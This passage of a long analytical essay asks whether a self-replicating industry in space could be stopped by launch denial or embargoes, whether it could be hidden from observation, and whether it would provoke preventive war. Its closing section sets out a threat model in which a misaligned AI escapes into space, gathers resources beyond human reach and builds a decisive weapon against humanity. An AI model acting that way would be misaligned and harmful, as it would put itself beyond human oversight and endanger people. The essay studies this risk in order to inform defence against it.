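No country has deployed such a system. The US Space Force gave 12 companies contracts for interceptor prototypes in April 2026, with $3.2 billion for the work, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site relaying a Bloomberg report. *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the two companies had completed ground tests by August. Golden Dome's first large-scale tests focused on command and control and software, according to a general quoted in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (Easley, 2026). The Pentagon later dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest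 to write the software that would manage the interceptors, and two more from work on launching them from satellites.

Cost may end the interceptor project before it can threaten anyone's rockets. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that building and launching the network could cost more than $700 billion, The Insider reports. It estimates that all of Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Says China Recently Tested Space Weapon* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has promised to abandon the interceptors if they prove too expensive, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 question both the price and the need. But a much smaller network aimed at a few space rockets would cost much less, so cancelling the missile defence plan wouldn't rule out launch denial.

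### How rivals could respond

If only one or two satellites could reach a rival's launch site at a given moment, the rival could disable those and launch through the gap without destroying the rest of the network. Forethought's summary of the episode with Parrack and Davidson lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as other possible responses. Strikes on the network owner's launch sites would weaken the network over time, because the owner couldn't launch replacement satellites.

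China and Russia already have some of the tools. In December 2026, the Pentagon confirmed that China had tested a weapon in orbit. Reuters reported that the test took place in late October and that the weapon could attack another satellite with a missile or physical projectile. The United States has acknowledged that it has also deployed weapons in space. FPRI (2025) reports that China has also invested in a system for bombarding targets from orbit to get around space-based missile defences. CSIS describes reports that Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon and a separate weapon that would release thousands of dense pellets into low orbit.

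Rivals could also act before the network existed. CSIS suggests that China or Russia might ban satellites armed with missiles from flying over its territory and threaten to shoot them down. Such a ban would conflict with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which gives every state free use of space. But the United States would still have to accept the ban or risk a fight over each satellite, because satellites in low orbit can't avoid flying over other countries.

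The network's owner could defend it. A workshop summary from CGSR (2025), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, recommends "multi-role defenders" that could protect satellites as well as stop missiles, and argues against building separate systems for offence and defence. Combining these roles would make the network harder to attack but give rivals more reason to see it as a threat to their own launches.

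The leader would also have to maintain the blockade, perhaps until its industry in space had doubled ten times, since a rival ten doublings behind would need thousands of flights to catch up. If that industry doubled every year, this would take ten years, and the leader would have to replace its whole network twice while rivals attacked it. If it doubled every month, the blockade would last ten months and the network would need few replacements. A blockade is therefore much more plausible if self-replicating industry grows very fast. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to lock rivals out but hold back from using it. Shooting down another nuclear power's rockets could start a war, and the risk depends on how close the rival thinks it is to losing permanently.

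### When supply from Earth stops mattering

Controlling launches also gives governments power over an industry already in space, for as long as it needs parts from Earth. How quickly an embargo would work depends on the industry's closure, the share of its own mass that it can make. If the industry has stored imported parts equal to a tenth of its own mass when the embargo begins, and imports a fraction i of the mass of each new machine, it can build 0.1/i times its existing mass. It can therefore double log₂(1 + 0.1/i) times before the parts run out.

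| Closure by mass | Growth after the embargo begins | Doublings before parts run out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2-fold | 1 |
| 96% | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| 99% | 11-fold | 3.5 |
| 99.9% | 101-fold | 6.7 |
| 99.999% | 10,001-fold | 13.3 |

The table ignores wear, which would use up some of the stored parts. An embargo would stop an industry with 96% closure within two doublings, but one that imported only bare chips could grow 10,000-fold, and by then it might have learned to make its own chips. Earth's surface therefore stops being a chokepoint somewhat before the industry can make everything itself.

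Bare chips are also light enough that a single rocket could carry all that a 100-tonne seed needs for its first ten doublings, so an embargo that began after that launch would come too late to stop them.

Control of launches can help either side while the leader's space industry still depends on Earth. Once it doesn't, an embargo on launches can no longer stop it, and control of launches mainly helps the leader. Other governments would still need to launch rockets to send their own seeds or attack the leader's industry, and the leader could try to block them from space.

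### What governments could do before then

Governments could restrict exports of parts that an industry in space can't make for itself, especially chips. This power is more widely shared than control of launch. The United States has most of the world's launch capacity, but it depends on Taiwanese chip factories and on chip-making machines from the Netherlands and Japan. These countries could refuse to supply an American company, or an American government, that seemed to be trying to seize the solar system. They would have to act while the industry still imported a lot from Earth, and more chip factories in the United States would reduce their leverage.

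Launch licences offer a more direct way to stop a company. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches and reviews payloads for risks to safety, national security and foreign policy, so it could refuse to license the launch of a self-replicating seed. But launches the government carries out for itself don't need a licence, so the system wouldn't restrain a government that wanted to dominate space. American policy has also moved towards lighter regulation, and Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) attributes SpaceX's dominance to a long push to deregulate space.

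Inspecting payloads would be less effective against seeds than against debris. Thousands of tonnes of sand have no innocent purpose, but a self-replicating factory consists of excavators, furnaces, robots and solar cells, which a scientific base on the Moon might also need. Inspectors would have to judge whether the machines could make more of themselves, which depends on how the machines work together and might change with a software update. Inspectors could still count chip shipments and require companies to report what they had already landed.

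A government's strongest measure would be to take control of the launch companies, whose sites and managers are within its reach. This would be difficult for the American government because it needs SpaceX. The company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national-security missions in 2025 and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump, Musk said SpaceX would begin retiring the capsule that carries American astronauts to the station, though he withdrew the threat within hours.

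CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a concentrated launch market weakens the government's bargaining power. Terzi argues in the Bennett School article that restraining SpaceX would slow the United States in its race with China, so no administration has a strong incentive to do it. Britain took two centuries to bring the East India Company under control, and he doubts that governments have that long in space. Paying for a second large launch company would give the government an alternative. Until one exists, the government would be very reluctant to use its strongest power over SpaceX.

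## Could an industrial build-up in space be hidden?

Governments can counter a build-up with launch licences, embargoes or seeds of their own only if they notice it while it is small. Space situational awareness, the detection, tracking and identification of objects and activity in space, is very good for rocket launches and low orbits. It gets much worse with distance and is poorest near the Sun, where a Dyson swarm would be.

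### Launches

Nobody can launch a large rocket in secret. Infrared satellites detect rockets soon after take-off, seismometers and the low-frequency microphones used to monitor nuclear tests pick up many launches, and companies sell satellite photographs of launch sites. There are also few organisations to watch. The venture capital firm a16z counts only 14 that successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025: four American, six Chinese and four from elsewhere.

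It is harder to know what a rocket carries, and launch traffic is growing. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) recorded over 300 launches and more than 4,000 new satellites in 2025. President Trump signed a policy on 20 August 2026 that aims to make over 1,000 launches and re-entries a year possible by 2030, according to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026). China recovered its first orbital boosters that summer, so its launch rate will probably rise too.

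Landing a 100-tonne seed on the Moon would take about four flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes to orbit. Four flights would hardly stand out among 300, let alone 1,000, if the owner described the cargo as equipment for a scientific base. Without payload inspections, other governments would have to rely on that description.

### Objects in Earth orbit

Radars track objects down to about 10 centimetres across in low orbit, and telescopes can follow objects roughly a metre across near geostationary orbit. ESA combined American and Russian data and counted 44,964 objects orbiting Earth at the end of 2025, about 3,300 more than its *Space Environment Statistics* (2025) listed that May. ESA couldn't trace 11,087 of the 44,964 to a launch.

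| Orbit | Known objects | Objects of unknown origin | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 2,000 km) | 25,060 | 45 | 0.2% |
| Geostationary (about 36,000 km) | 961 | 57 | 6% |
| Wider band around geostationary | 5,358 | 3,576 | 67% |
| Stretched orbits reaching beyond 40,000 km | 2,350 | 1,960 | 83% |
| All Earth orbits | 44,964 | 11,087 | 25% |

Most of the unknown objects are probably fragments of satellites and rocket stages rather than secret machines. The table still shows how quickly our knowledge declines with altitude.

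Anything as large as a factory would be obvious in Earth orbit. ESA puts the combined area of the known objects there at about 0.36 square kilometres, not counting debris of unknown size. One square kilometre of solar collectors would have almost three times that area.

The United States, the country most able to start a build-up, also keeps the main catalogue of objects in orbit. Its military has long run the catalogue, and the Commerce Department has been taking over the civilian part since late 2024. The United States doesn't publish the orbits of its secret satellites, but other networks and private companies also track objects in space, and they identified most of the fragments from satellites and rocket stages that broke up in 2025.

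### Beyond the Moon

A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object at the Moon's distance returns less than a billionth of the echo it would return from 2,000 kilometres away. Telescopes do better because the Sun lights their targets, but they must be pointed at the right part of the sky. The Moon's surface is easier to monitor because NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph it at about half a metre per pixel, which would easily show a solar roof tens of metres wide.

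Farther out, the only systematic watch is the search for dangerous asteroids. By late 2025 astronomers had found about 40,000 asteroids that come near Earth's orbit, but fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 that are wider than 140 metres. They can also mistake an artificial object for an asteroid. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the world's list of asteroids, announced a new one and withdrew it within a day because it was the Tesla car that SpaceX had launched in 2018.

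Telescopes on the ground can barely search the sky near the Sun. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 came from that direction, and nobody detected it beforehand. The best place to build a swarm of solar collectors is at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun in our sky, so the collectors would always be in the part that asteroid surveys mostly avoid.

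### Stone's case for concealment

Jordan Stone thinks a first mover could pass for an asteroid-mining company for many years, and suggests three ways to avoid notice. The company could make its collectors about a millimetre thick and keep them edge-on to Earth, so that they would be hard to see with telescopes. It could mine asteroids on the far side of the Sun. Or it could work in plain view, keeping its collectors near the asteroid and claiming that they only power the mine. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that someone could avoid notice, and then only briefly, but that a short time might be enough.

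Turning the collectors edge-on would be expensive. A collector has to face the Sun to work, and Earth is usually in a different direction. If the collector always keeps its edge towards Earth, the average share of sunlight that it can still catch is

2/π for r ≤ 1, and 2/(πr) for r > 1

where r is its distance from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1. This assumes that both move in circles in the same plane. A collector closer to the Sun than Earth would keep 64% of its power, but one in the middle of the asteroid belt (r of about 2.7) would keep only 24%. The growth rate would fall accordingly, and the asteroid, refinery and radiators would still be visible.

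A second telescope orbiting the Sun far from Earth would defeat the trick. A collector in the plane of the planets can't be edge-on to both telescopes unless it is also edge-on to the Sun, in which case it collects no sunlight.

An asteroid can stay hidden behind the Sun for long only if it takes almost exactly a year to orbit. If telescopes can't look within 45 degrees of the Sun, an asteroid in the middle of the asteroid belt would disappear for about five months at a time. One with an orbit 5% wider than Earth's would stay hidden for about seven years, which is long enough to matter, but few known asteroids have orbits like that.

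Mining can also accidentally move an asteroid. Stone lists several possible causes, including the loss of mass, the push from material thrown off the surface, and landings. He raises this as a safety problem, but the movement might also reveal a hidden operation. If a mine threw 1% of an asteroid's mass forwards or backwards along its orbit at 100 metres a second, the asteroid's speed would change by about a metre a second. After a year it would be roughly 95,000 kilometres from where astronomers expected it. A careful operator could avoid this by throwing equal amounts in opposite directions.

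### Could the research stay secret?

One critic of Stone's scenario doubts that a secret project would get far enough to need a hiding place, because most of the technology doesn't exist and the groups working on its parts are separate and short of money. The critic compared the gap between their work and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. Closing this gap quickly would take a coordinated programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

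History mostly suggests that an industrial build-up in space would be hard to hide from rivals. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from the public, but Soviet spies infiltrated it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that a bomb programme existed.

The objection is weaker if AI does most of the research. A company could then design the machines inside its own data centres with a small staff, and outsiders couldn't tell what the computing was for. It would still have to test the hardware, including in space, but it could do most of that openly, since a better mining robot is a legitimate commercial product. The company would mainly need to hide the project's purpose, which looks much easier than hiding the project itself.

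### What heat would reveal

An industrial plant that is hard to see in reflected light still gives off nearly all the sunlight it absorbs as heat, whatever its machines do with the energy first. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts. An asteroid 140 metres across has a cross-section of about 15,400 square metres, so it absorbs and re-radiates up to about 21 megawatts. A plant with dark collectors of the same area gives off about as much heat at a similar temperature, so it would look like an asteroid to an infrared telescope.

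One square kilometre of solar collectors absorbs about 1.4 gigawatts of sunlight and gives off as much heat as an asteroid 1.1 kilometres across. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, so a new one would attract attention. In the asteroid belt, it would be one of more than a million. But if the build-up doubled every year, its heat would too, unlike an asteroid's, so a telescope that measured the same objects repeatedly would eventually detect the one that kept getting brighter. The operator could delay this by pointing its radiators away from Earth.

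The time before rivals notice the industry can be counted in doublings of its size. NASA's 100-tonne seed draws about 1.7 megawatts. With panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity, it would need about 6,200 square metres, less than half the area of the 140-metre asteroid's disc. The table shows how far the industry would have grown by the time rivals noticed it, and how many 100-tonne flights a rival would need to land an equal amount of plant on the Moon.

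| Collector area when rivals notice | Doublings since the seed | Flights to match it | Doublings left until it uses as much energy as people do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 km² (a 140-metre rock) | 1.3 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 km² | 7.3 | 640 | 16 |
| 100 km² | 14 | 64,000 | 9.5 |

Rivals who notice the industry when its collectors cover one square kilometre have about 16 years to stop it if it doubles every year, or about 16 months if it doubles every month. They might have longer, because destroying collectors may be much cheaper than replacing them.

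Catching up becomes impractical much sooner. A rival that needed a year after noticing to build and land its own seed would be about eight doublings behind if industry doubled every year, and about 19 behind if it doubled every month. In the monthly case, governments would still have time to attack the leader but no realistic chance of matching it, so they might feel pressure to act on a suspicion.

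Better telescopes add more warning time if industry in space grows slowly. A telescope that can detect the plant when it is the size of a 140-metre rock, instead of when it covers one square kilometre, finds it six doublings earlier. That is six extra years of warning if industry doubles every year but only six months if it doubles every month, which may be less time than a government needs to agree on what it has seen.

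### Seeing activity without knowing its purpose

Mining, selling power and building a swarm all begin with excavators, refineries and large areas of solar panels. One square kilometre of panels at Earth's distance from the Sun would supply enough energy to make about 660,000 tonnes of steel a year, so an operator could plausibly claim to be running a steelworks.

Even in Earth orbit, observers struggle to tell why a satellite is moving or what it is for. ESA notes that a satellite's manoeuvre to avoid a collision can look the same as a routine orbit correction. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* points out that machines for removing debris could also attack satellites. Large collectors may soon be ordinary too. A square kilometre of collector would match the area of about 180 of SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites, assuming each is a square made up entirely of collector.

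How an operator uses its output would be more informative. Metal sold to Earth has to pass through space that radars watch. If an operator's collectors kept doubling while it shipped almost nothing, it would be putting nearly everything into growth. That wouldn't prove a bid for power, since many young companies reinvest all they earn. A fall in the number of parts needed from Earth for each new square kilometre of collectors would be a clearer warning, because the industry would soon be able to survive an embargo.

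Some operators might have no purpose to hide at first. A company could start out meaning only to mine, then find years later that it had a lead worth exploiting. Its early statements would have been true, so inspections at the time would have found no deception.

### What more watching would add

Declarations would give observers something to check. States that have joined an existing convention must keep a register of what they launch and send information to the United Nations. ESA reports that the delay between launch and registration is falling and that some states now register old objects retroactively. But a register of launches would reveal little about an industry that builds most of its machines in space. Operators would also have to declare their collector area, the number of plants, and the parts they import. Observers could then measure the heat with an infrared telescope and compare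 it with the declared area. An operator that declared a tenth of a square kilometre but gave off 1.4 gigawatts would have to explain the difference.

NASA plans to launch one suitable telescope, NEO Surveyor, as early as 2027. It will search for asteroids by their heat, as close as 45 degrees to the Sun. That improves on ground-based telescopes, but NEO Surveyor would still miss collectors at Mercury's distance. Watching those would take a telescope that orbited closer to the Sun than they do and looked outwards. A telescope that orbited far from Earth would cover the far side of the Sun. Neither telescope requires new physics, and both would be cheap for a government that took the danger seriously.

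Inspectors could learn things that telescopes can't show, such as whether the machines on an asteroid make only metal or also make more machines. The technology for close inspection is beginning to work near Earth. According to Stanford University, only a handful of missions have shown they can approach and work close to other objects in orbit. Stanford also describes a camera system, tested on NASA's Starling satellites, that can track and characterise nearby objects.

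Visits to an asteroid would be harder, because a fast-growing industry could become much larger before the inspectors arrived. Inspection would therefore require instruments that travelled with the first machines and stayed. A guardian AI on every mining plant, like those Forethought suggests for interstellar probes, could report a change of use as it happened, but other governments would need a way to check that it answered to them and not to the plant's owner.

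## Would a rival's imminent lead in space provoke war?

A government that saw another country's industry pulling ahead in space, and knew it couldn't catch up, would have to choose between accepting the result and attacking while it still had a chance. Political scientists call such an attack preventive war, which a state starts because it expects a rival to be much stronger later. In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that one country could outgrow the others without aggression, but he sets aside whether the others would use force to stop it.

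### Why a promise may not be enough

War is wasteful, so two governments can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they have equal chances of winning, and a war would destroy a tenth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 45% of the original total from a war, half of the nine-tenths that survives, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 45%. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. Sometimes they misjudge each other, because both gain by bluffing about their strength and resolve. But even fully informed leaders can fail to agree if one side can't bind itself to keep the deal, which is known as the commitment problem.

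A country that is about to become much stronger could promise to share its future gains, but no court or police force could make it keep the promise. Once it was stronger, it would gain more by breaking it. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while the odds are still even.

Powell (2006) models this as two countries dividing a fixed amount in every period, such as a year's income from a territory. A war in the first period decides who gets everything from then on. With the numbers above, the declining country expects 0.45 per period from fighting. The rising country can offer at most the whole first period, worth 1, for peace, because by the second it will be strong enough to take everything. If there are two periods, the declining country expects 0.9 from war and 1 from peace, so it keeps the peace. If there are three, it expects 1.35 from war, so it fights.

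The weaker side might still get something in peace, though, because the stronger side might avoid a war by giving up a share equal to what the war would destroy. The table compares the two cases.

| Share that war destroys | War's yield per period | Periods needed for war to pay if the weaker side ends up with nothing | Periods needed if it keeps a share equal to war's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 3 | 3 |
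| 30% | 0.35 | 3 | 15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5 | never |
| 90% | 0.05 | 21 | never |

Even a ruinous war is worth fighting for the weaker side if it expects to lose everything and enough of the future is at stake. But a war that destroys a third or more is never worth fighting if that side can count on keeping something.

Fearon argues that a declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, so it need not expect an invasion. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling more of the world's oil would have given it much more bargaining power. A country losing the contest for the Sun could similarly have secure borders but be losing its say over the solar system. Davidson suggests that the leading country might promise to respect its sovereignty, but that wouldn't address this loss.

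Germany's fear of Russia's growing army in 1914 is the standard historical example. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have held it to that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks Germany's fear did not cause the First World War by itself but made German leaders more willing to risk war.

### How space changes the calculation

A Dyson swarm would produce about as large a shift in power as anyone can imagine, and the shift would last for an enormous number of periods. That seems to put the contest for the Sun far beyond every finite threshold in the table, but the risk of war also depends on what leaders value. A nuclear war on Earth would destroy cities and kill hundreds of millions of people, but it would not reduce the Sun's output. A leader who cared only about energy might see the loss as close to zero, while one who cared about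 the country's current population would see it as close to total. Nearly all governments are much closer to the second position, so the size of the potential gain is a weaker reason for war than it looks.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In Powell's model, if both sides care enough about the future, they can't avoid war when the rising side's chance of winning grows in a single period by more than

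d/(1 − d)

where d is the share that war destroys. If d is a tenth, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. We can think of a period as the time a government needs to notice a change and act on it. Suppose that is a year, and that a rival's chance of winning falls steadily from 50% to zero while the leader's industry doubles ten times. If industry doubles every year, the rival loses 5 points a year, and the leader can keep buying peace with concessions. If it doubles every month, the rival loses all 50 points before it can respond. Very fast growth would therefore make war more likely as well as making the lead larger.

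It would also be hard to say when the rival's last chance had passed. A lead of about ten doublings makes it impractical to catch up by launching more plant, but an industry might stop needing parts from Earth before or after it reached that lead. In *Strategic Trajectories*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Clayton Swope described the present contest between the United States and China as "a race that has no end". From January to late November 2025, the United States put over 2,000 payloads into orbit and China around 250, and China responded by building more rockets and satellite factories.

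Without a clear deadline, a government can always find a reason to wait for one more doubling. A nervous government might strike early because it knows there is a deadline but not when it falls. I expect delay to be more common, since it requires no decision.

Secrecy more clearly raises the risk of war. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), rivals that can see each other's military investments perfectly stay at peace, because the threat of preventive war deters any large build-up. If investments can be hidden, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and present its rivals with the result. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro use the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly meant to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In space, rivals can easily see rockets but not the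 purpose of the machines they carry, so an honest mining company might lose its equipment to an attack on a suspected seed.

David Lake notes, in a reply to Debs and Monteiro on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, that the lag between an investment and its military payoff gives rivals an opportunity to attack. If space industry doubled every year, a seed would need decades to rival Earth's economy, so a suspicious government would usually have time to investigate before attacking. Monthly doubling would leave far less time.

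An attack on a seed would also carry unusually little risk for the attacker. The seed might be a single cluster of machines on the Moon with nobody near it, so it could be destroyed without killing anyone. Its owner would still be weak in space and might prefer to send another seed rather than start a war over the first. An attack on hardware in space is therefore much more likely than a war on Earth, though it could lead to one.

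Weak and rising states don't always keep the peace, however. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were rising when they entered the Second World War, which the models of Fearon and Powell don't predict. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months after the United States cut off its oil. A country facing a launch blockade or a chip embargo might respond the same way, so measures intended to contain a build-up could provoke a war.

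Small concessions are also risky when they give up a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to hand over some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A demand for sole use of a few sunlit ridges near the Moon's south pole might look equally minor and also be refused.

### Wars that governments considered

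From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it knew that the Soviet Union would eventually get them. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of striking first became widespread in American military planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against an ideal of never striking first. They also had reason to doubt that it would work. According to the historian Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities wouldn't defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb three months later. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to bring about peace in August 1950, the administration disowned his remarks.

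Eisenhower returned to the question in 1953 for a different reason, in a letter that Powell quotes. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". His administration had formally rejected preventive war by the end of 1954. Powell shows that Eisenhower's reasoning can hold even if the balance of power never shifts. At least one side prefers war if deterring each other would take a larger share of the two sides' combined output than war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth, they would have to spend more than a tenth of their output on deterrence forever. Golden Dome's estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years is about 0.2% of present American output each year, so this motive is weak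 today.

The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy to Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb, Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. American officials weren't sure they knew where all the facilities were, and they expected China to rebuild any they destroyed. A State Department study had also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power.

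These decisions fit the theory reasonably well. War against the Soviet Union looked damaging and unlikely to succeed, and the expected shift in power toward China was small. In both cases the United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed rival by keeping a larger arsenal, and a state that came late to nuclear weapons could still build enough to protect itself. A state that came late to space might have no comparable way to protect itself. Past restraint is therefore only moderately reassuring about a contest for the Sun's energy.

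Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 may be a closer parallel. The reactor was a single site near Baghdad that wasn't yet running, and one air raid wrecked it. Iraq didn't retaliate with a new war, but it began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. A country that lost a seed on the near side of the Moon might likewise put the next one on the far side or on an asteroid.

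Governments also have options between war and acceptance. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that isn't sure whether the rising state is hostile. If the declining state contains its rival in limited ways, a hostile rival has less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly gestures become more believable. In the model, these signals can prevent war even when the shift in power is large, and war is rational only if the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict. In space, containment might mean limiting chip exports while building rockets and seeds of one's own. However, friendly behaviour takes time to observe, and an industry that doubled every month would leave very little time.

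### Sabotage in place of war

In March 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for states to stop a rival from dominating through AI without going to war. It argued that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of the most advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage it, and that if every state expected this, none would make the bid. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in the training of AI models, move on to cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. The three named this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the situation of the great powers.

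In terms of the commitment problem, sabotage slows the shift in power. A setback of a few months might keep the change in each period too small to make war worthwhile, while causing a tiny fraction of a war's losses. Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND objected that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is misleading. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas this scheme relies on attacking first, over something the rival hasn't yet done. Delaney and Wildeford doubted that governments could see a rival's AI progress clearly enough to know when to act, or that sabotage would set it back for long. These objections are serious because a company can copy an AI model in minutes and spread its training over several sites, so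 a government could bomb a data centre, start a conflict and gain only a few weeks.

Sabotage would probably work better against a first seed than against AI. A seed can't be copied over a network, and it has to sit on a launch pad where others can see it. A fault in its chips or software might also ruin it without revealing who was responsible. But this opportunity is short, because once the industry has spread to several asteroids, a saboteur has to reach all of them, whereas a data centre on Earth stays within reach.

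A war over AI might also begin before anyone lands a factory on the Moon. A self-replicating industry would probably depend on very capable AI, so a country close to building one would already have AI that frightened its rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

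### Could dominance in space break nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect that a declining power could tolerate a rival's lead. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy argues that in a contest between nuclear states, the side that cares more and will run greater risks tends to prevail, even if the other is richer or better armed. He and his fellow guest Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think that AI's ability to give one country dominance will stay limited as long as its rivals have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

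A secure second strike weakens the motive for preventive war because it makes fighting now more destructive and guarantees that the weaker side will keep something later, which puts the contest in the last column of the table above. A country confident of its deterrent might let a rival have the Sun rather than risk its cities. If the rival's lead threatened the deterrent itself, the country would expect to lose everything and would have much more reason to attack.

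Parrack and Davidson discuss whether dominance in space could break deterrence, according to a summary in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026). A dominant power would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons on the ground and at sea, then shoot down whatever the rival still managed to launch. Satellites could help with both tasks, but both would have to be done almost perfectly. China has roughly 600 warheads. If a first strike missed 5% of them, 30 would be left, and the defence would need a 99.65% chance of stopping each one to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. Lalwani asks whether a president would act on an AI system's claim to know with certainty where all of China's weapons were, since nobody could test the claim without starting the war.

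Building enough interceptors is also a problem. Swope says that SpaceX can make about 70 satellites a week. At that rate, it could maintain about 18,000 if each lasted five years. Lair and colleagues calculate that a defence against China's densest silo field would need about 27,000 interceptors. American planners have proposed interceptors in orbit since 1961, but no administration has deployed them.

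A self-replicating industry could remove the limit on the number of interceptors by building millions of them from lunar metal. Some nuclear weapons would still be hard to stop. Cruise missiles fly through the lower atmosphere, a submarine can fire from close to the coast, and a bomb in a ship's hold never passes through space. A rival with several years of warning could shift its arsenal towards such weapons, so the danger to deterrence is greatest if the leader's industry grows too fast for rivals to adapt.

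Parrack expects that the United States would build such a capability but not use it, and the American nuclear monopoly is a precedent. Under Truman, the United States had a far greater military advantage than any country has had since, and he didn't use it for a preventive war. But he had strong practical reasons for restraint, including the Joint Chiefs' doubts that a war would succeed. A president whose advisers expected an easy victory would not have that reason.

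American restraint also wouldn't reassure Russia or China, because they couldn't rely on a later president to show it. Even unused, the capability would give America more leverage in every dispute, and both countries would be under the most pressure to attack while the network was still incomplete. One way to attack would be with Russia's suspected nuclear anti-satellite weapon, though CSIS's *Nukes in Space* (2025) records an American official saying in 2024 that Russia hadn't deployed it. A nuclear explosion in low orbit would disable many countries' satellites, including Russia's own, so it would make sense mainly for a government that expected to lose the use of space anyway.

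## Could a misaligned AI escape into space?

A government can bargain with a rival state, embargo it or threaten its cities, but it could do little of this to an AI that had no cities and needed nothing from Earth. Some people who study AI risk therefore worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might leave the planet, gather resources where nobody could reach it, and return much stronger.

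### Barten's argument

Barten warns in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* that a hostile AI could arm itself in space while the defenders stayed on Earth. This warning depends on four conditions.

1. Nobody uses the first superintelligent AI to stop others from building more.
2. The AI systems that defend people answer to institutions that don't expand into space.
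3. A hostile AI gets into space. It might be misaligned, or it might obey someone who means harm.
4. It turns the resources there into a decisive weapon. Barten's examples are a laser with a beam wider than Earth and a meteorite large enough to cause extinction.

He concludes that if all four conditions hold, the attacker wins and humanity may die out. The second condition is unusual because people normally want an AI to stay within its mandate, but here a defender that did so would leave the rest of the solar system to an attacker with no mandate.

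Barten sees three possible responses. Governments could pause AI development. The first trustworthy superintelligent AI could stop anyone from ever building a dangerous one, which AI safety researchers call a "pivotal act". Or people could put the defending systems under organisations that do intend to expand into space. He describes the essay as a quick draft written after a few hours' thought.

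### Must the defender expand too?

Barten's general rule is that defenders must gather enough resources to defeat any weapon that an attacker could build from the rest. How much is enough depends on how efficient defence is. Suppose the defender needs q units of energy to hold off each unit the attacker has. If the defender holds a share m of the Sun's output and the attacker could take everything else, the defender is safe when

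m ≥ q/(1 + q)

| Energy needed to hold off one unit (q) | Smallest safe share of the Sun's output | Multiple of the sunlight that Earth intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.1 billion |
| 1/5 | 17% | 370 million |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 2.2 million |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2,200 |

The second row uses Stone's guess about how well one star system could defend itself against another. A defender that never left Earth would be safe only if q were below about one in 2 billion, even if it used all the sunlight the planet intercepts.

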